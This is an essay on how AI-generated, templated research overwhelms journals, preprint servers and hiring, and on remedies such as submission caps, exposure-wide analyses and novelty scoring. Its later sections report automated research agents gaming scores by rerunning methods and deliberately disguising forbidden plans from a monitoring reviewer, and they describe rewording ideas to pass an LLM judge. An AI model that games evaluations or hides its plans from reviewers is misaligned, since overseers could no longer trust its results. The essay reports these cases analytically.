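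Varied analyses can still share an error that comes from the prompt. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates barely changed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four models and five "personas" to run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets. The rate of support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the persona most eager for confirmation than with the most sceptical one.

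All analyses of a dataset share its flaws. Analyzing the data in many ways shows how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

Changing the assumption helps much more. Suppose that five of the ten safety studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and that each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true. Ten passes now give odds of 38 to 1 that the model is safe, and the chance that it is unsafe falls from 19% to 2.6%.

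Calculating the effective sample size leads to the same advice. Ten results with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones. Adding 990 more of the same kind raises this to 2.0, but adding one fully independent result to the original ten raises it to 2.8, if the analyst weights the results properly.

### Mapping the shared assumptions

As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the Bayesian belief network from safety engineering. In this diagram, each claim, assumption and result is a node, and arrows show which nodes affect the probability of others. The worked example is a small network in which arrows run from "the model is safe" and "the assumption is true" to each of the ten results. When someone enters the results, software updates every probability together, so it does not count the shared assumption ten times.

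The network needs a probability for every combination of causes. A study that depends on five yes-or-no assumptions and on whether the model is safe needs 64 probabilities. Experts would have to estimate many of these by judgment, and they may share biases. The network also can't account for an assumption that nobody has noticed. If the shared assumption is missing from the diagram, the odds go back to 59,049 to 1.

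*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a related method. Barrett and colleagues used confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, to assess a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked certain dangerous abilities. They found that the tests only weakly supported the argument's stronger claims. So formal methods can expose a weak safety argument, but weighing the evidence for a claim is a different task from mapping the assumptions that many studies share.

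Gao and Xiao automated part of the search for hidden assumptions in data analysis. One agent lists the choices the researchers could have made, another rules out the invalid ones, and a third runs combinations of the rest. They applied this method to ten published studies at a median cost of $56 each. In two, no valid combination supported the published conclusion at the required level of significance. In another, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The method can find such an influential choice only if an agent lists it.

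### Compactification

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, which would replace a large body of papers with a few new ones. An AI agent would periodically write a small set of research outputs meant to contain what could be learned from the whole collection. A separate agent would read only this set and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would produce a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise it.

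People would then have far fewer papers to check and fewer possible connections between them. Choosing the most important existing papers would also reduce the number, but reviewers would have to trust an agent's choice, whereas compactification at least gives them a score.

The score measures how well the new papers represent the old ones, not whether the old ones are right. If a thousand papers share a false assumption, a perfect compactification will reproduce their false conclusions. The compactification could still help if it states the assumption clearly enough for a reviewer to question it, but the score does not reward this.

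The predicting agent might also guess many conclusions without reading anything, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the papers. Researchers could allow for this by measuring how much its predictions improve after it reads the new set. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification as an idea for future research and do not report testing it. They also suggest testing how well agents predict correlated events, which would check directly whether agents can combine this kind of evidence.

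### New ideas and independent evidence

Novelty and independence are easy to confuse because a group of similar papers may lack both, but a paper that repeats an old idea can still provide new evidence. If ten laboratories test the same training method on different models, with different measures of safety, the last nine papers contain no new method. The ten papers together may still provide strong evidence that the method works, because few errors could affect all of them.

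Results from different methods can also share the same source of error. Suppose ten agents invent ten different ways to reduce sycophancy, and the same LLM judge scores them all. If the judge scores blunt answers as more honest than they are, all ten methods could score well by making the model ruder. A novelty measure would correctly count ten ideas, but the evidence for all ten would depend on one faulty judge.

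The August study has a milder example. When the researchers required more surprising methods for sycophancy, the new winner beat the conventional one on the benchmarks but did worse in separate audits. The audits revealed this because they measured the model's behaviour differently.

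## What can journals, conferences and research programmes do about it?

Large numbers of similar papers are hard to weigh as evidence and take a lot of time to check. Some organisations have responded by accepting fewer papers, and others by asking for more in each one. Changing what earns credit, or what counts as one publication, would go further.

### Limits on volume

arXiv, the largest website for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last batch led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

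Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time, in every subject. Moderators used to set such limits at their own discretion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay good ones by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). arXiv calls the limit a stopgap.

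A limit of two papers a month still allows 24 a year, which is enough for someone refilling a template. The limit also applies only to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five co-authors taking turns could post 120 papers a year.

In October, the first month of the two-paper cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This doesn't show that the cap failed, because the total might have been higher without it. But if everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,076 people submitted, and a limit per person can't do much about growth in the number of submitters. A better test would be whether moderators now get to good papers sooner.

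The cap also delays productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. A scientist with three good papers in October has to hold one back or find a co-author to submit it, while someone with two worthless papers can still submit both.

SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, limited volume by topic instead. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away papers about AI models regardless of their quality, while accepting some empirical research on AI in society. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy.

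Under the 2027 *Call for Papers* for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Co-authors can't avoid the limit by taking turns submitting, because it counts every listed author. As a check on the authors, STOC also requires them to give their names, post the paper on arXiv before the deadline and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it.

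An author must appear in the video and give the talk in person. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set a deadline of 16 November and treat any paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's organisers worry that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. A video adds human work to every paper, however little work the paper took, and can add work for reviewers too. STOC listed 1,665 submissions in early November. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

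The previous two editions of STOC drew about 800 submissions each, and the organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions more than doubled, while those to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. Those conferences had earlier deadlines than STOC in a year of rapid progress in AI, so the comparison is little evidence of whether STOC's rules worked. The list of submissions also predates the video deadline, which may have removed some papers.

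Reviewers who can see authors' names may favour famous authors, and a compulsory video talk may count against nervous speakers or people less fluent in English. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions. The video tests understanding rather than novelty, and a researcher may fully understand their own templated paper.

### Demands for more substance

The publisher Frontiers has a rule aimed at templates, described in the Chinese-language news report *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026). If a manuscript contains only bioinformatics, computation on public data such as NHANES, or Mendelian randomization, its authors must add new experimental validation or further data from their own institution. Last year Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, including more than 3,000 based on NHANES.

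That is a lot of manuscripts, given that all journals together published 5,182 NHANES papers in 2024. But a rejected author can try another journal, and the totals don't show how many got published that way.

They also don't show how much honest work Frontiers turned away. Of the 28 papers on depression that Suchak and colleagues re-examined, 13 reported a link that survived correction for multiple tests. If the 3,000 rejected manuscripts were similar, roughly 1,400 reported a link that would survive. The rejected manuscripts may well have been worse than published ones, so the true figure could be much lower.

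New data can be as useful as a replication, but only if they test the same claim. An author could satisfy the wording of the rule with a small experiment that has little to do with the paper, and a paper mill could fabricate one.

The rule most burdens researchers who have no laboratory or patients of their own, because public data may be the only data they can get. Taken literally, it would also apply to the atlas by Patel and colleagues, one of the better uses of NHANES.

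Other publishers rely more on screening. Springer Nature uses software and expert checks to find unethical or fraudulent papers, and the NEJM Group is testing ways to identify AI-generated content. Neither approach is designed to find templates, and AI-generated content may also come from a scientist writing up a new idea.

### Changes to what earns credit

Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, blames pressure to publish for much of the flood and wants universities to stop encouraging researchers to publish so much. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a hiring proposal from a group of theoretical computer scientists. Committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for instance by having them explain the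 mathematics at a blackboard.

When a committee counts papers, a person's thirtieth paper counts as much as the first. If the committee considers only three papers per person, another paper helps only if it is better than one of the current best three. If the quality of someone's papers varies at random, the thirtieth has a 10% chance (3/30) of being in the top three. Authors can still gain by producing many papers and choosing the best, but much less than when every paper counts. They gain even less from versions of one template, which will rarely differ much in quality.

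This way of hiring already exists in parts of Europe. *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, by Huiberts, describes hiring committees that ask each applicant to attach three papers, and says that German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants on a few selected publications. Every committee Huiberts has served on made this request, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. These examples show that the practice is workable, but not how much it reduces the number of papers people write.

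Committees also have to read the papers. Fortnow repeats an old joke about hiring: "Deans can't read but they can count." As a department chair, Fortnow asked each candidate for a single paper but was not sure that anyone always read it.

Asking authors to disclose their use of AI is a weaker test than questioning them about the work. Fortnow expects people to word their disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates. However, answering questions well doesn't show that a candidate had the idea, since the candidate could have studied an AI-generated proof until they understood it. That may be acceptable if the committee wants someone who understands the subject.

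The July 2026 date also favours senior candidates, who can submit any number of older papers, while a student who began publishing in August can submit only three.

Candidates can respond to new standards only if they know about them. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, urges mathematics departments to state in this year's job advertisements which activities they value, and then to give those activities real weight in hiring. Otherwise students have to guess whether committees still count papers, and it is safer for them to assume so and write more.

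### Publishing the whole template at once

If one design can answer 5,000 questions, researchers could answer all of them in a single paper or database. Epidemiologists call this an exposure-wide analysis, and it resembles genetic studies that test a huge number of variants together. The researchers list the exposures and outcomes in advance, run the same regression on every pair, correct for the total number of tests and publish every result, including those that show no association. The atlas by Patel and colleagues is an example.

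The choice of correction matters a great deal. With the Bonferroni correction, a result would need a p-value below 0.00001. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k at which

p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / 5,000

Every result up to that rank passes. If 75 results pass, for example, the threshold is 0.00075. This keeps the expected share of false results to about 5% if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

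The table applies each method to the grid from earlier sections, again with 250 real associations and 80% power at the usual threshold.

| Rule | Real associations found | False ones | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every pair | 200 | 238 | 54% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 13 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.05, then 0.05 again on new participants | 160 | 12 | 7% |

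The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false results but also loses 187 of the 200 real ones. Retesting the 438 significant pairs works far better, but it requires recruiting new participants. A complete database makes retesting easier because a later team can see which associations narrowly missed the threshold as well as which passed.

Reporting all the pairs together also makes repetition obvious. An editor who receives a paper on cadmium and hearing loss can look up the pair and ask what the paper adds.

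A separate paper on one exposure and one outcome may add quite a lot to an exposure-wide analysis, because a single set of adjustments won't suit 5,000 different questions. The adjustments for diet and access to food that mattered for vitamin D and depression might be wrong for cadmium. An exposure-wide analysis is therefore a way to find candidates, and a separate paper on one pair is worth publishing if it has new data or a better design than the database allows.

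The main obstacle is credit, because authors who publish the grid as one paper give up 437 others. That would be a foolish choice if committees count papers, but an easy one if they consider only three papers from each author.

### Keeping automated research readable

A company or institute that runs automated researchers can decide what the agents must record. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent wrote a paper before training, which had to include the data, the training settings and at least five references. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and an agent that edited approved code had to get it approved again.

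This doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. The paper is accurate in such a case, but the score is misleading. The best score from ten runs of one method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. The remedy is a shared record that links repeated runs and reports their average.

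A shared record also helps agents avoid repeating others' work, but it can draw them all towards whichever method scores highest. One compromise would be to show agents every failed method and hide the ranking until late in the run. Nobody has tested whether this would preserve variety without lowering scores.

Reports on a run should group the results by method family and give the number of methods tried, the typical score and the best score for each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 methods will look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. If all 150 were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average.

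Tests in unfamiliar settings help to correct for this. For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents. The hidden test for prompt injection moved to a setting in which the model uses tools, which is a demanding change. The hidden test for power seeking only used new games from a benchmark the agents already knew. The team chose its final methods partly by their hidden scores, so those scores were no longer a completely fair test of the chosen methods. To test them fairly, the team used separate audits that played no part in the choice.

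Someone still has to read the results. Reading all 1,601 papers at half an hour each would take about 800 hours. The ten failures had seven to ten method families each, so an expert who read only three papers from each family would need 105 to 150 hours.

Research programmes could build an interface where each agent returns its results, code, logs and a written report in the same format. Software would sort these packages into clusters, and experts would focus on the clusters and the conflicts between them. The aim is to give a person one updated view of the question instead of a pile of reports. A common format makes the work easier to check, but it may discourage agents from trying things that don't fit. Trials with a few agents can't show whether the approach works with hundreds.

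The sorting can also hide important differences between papers. If 5% of the papers in a large cluster contain a different idea that the software missed, a reader who picks three at random has only a 14% chance of seeing one. Readers should therefore look at more than three papers from the biggest clusters, and at all the isolated papers.

### When a novelty score becomes a target

Once a novelty score decides which papers get published, or which ideas an agent may test, authors and agents have a reason to raise it, and they can often do so without having a new idea. This is a drawback of letting software score every paper and reject the low scorers, even if that seems simpler.

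One way to raise a novelty score is to move a known method to a field where nobody has used it. In the simple embedding model from earlier, this raises the minimum distance from 0 to 0.3, as much as inventing an entirely new method would. With a measure based on unusual journal pairs, a single citation to a distant field may be enough to raise the score.

Another way is to change the wording, as in the LLM-written proposal with the "resonance graph". Repeated attempts make this easier. Suppose a judge gives an idea an average score of 45 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 across different wordings. One version has about a 7% chance of passing a threshold of 60, but the chance that at least one of 20 independent versions passes is about 75%. An agent that keeps whatever passes will end up with flattering descriptions even if nobody intends to deceive the judge.

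In eight of the 39 cheating cases, an agent deliberately tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One planned to copy the form of a test and noted, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". The reviewer was checking whether plans followed the rules, not whether they were novel, but the same trick could work on a novelty judge. None of the eight attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard.

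The responses described above differ in how well they resist such tricks:

| Response | Does new wording help? | Does a new field help? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on submissions | Less, because there are fewer attempts | Less, for the same reason | More people can submit |
| New data required | No | No, since the new field needs data too | Irrelevant or invented data |
| Three works and live questions | A little | Yes, if the examiners don't know the source | Examiners' time |
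| Whole template in one database | No, once someone merges the synonyms | Only if the database leaves out that field | One design for every question |
| Tests in unseen settings | No, the model behaves the same | No | They measure usefulness, not novelty |

A research programme that still wants a novelty score can make it harder to game by scoring the code as well as the description and by including papers from other fields in the reference pool. Limiting each idea to two submissions would cut the 75% chance in the example to 13%. The score is safest when used to choose which papers an expert reads first, with a few low-scoring papers added at random to show what the judge is missing.
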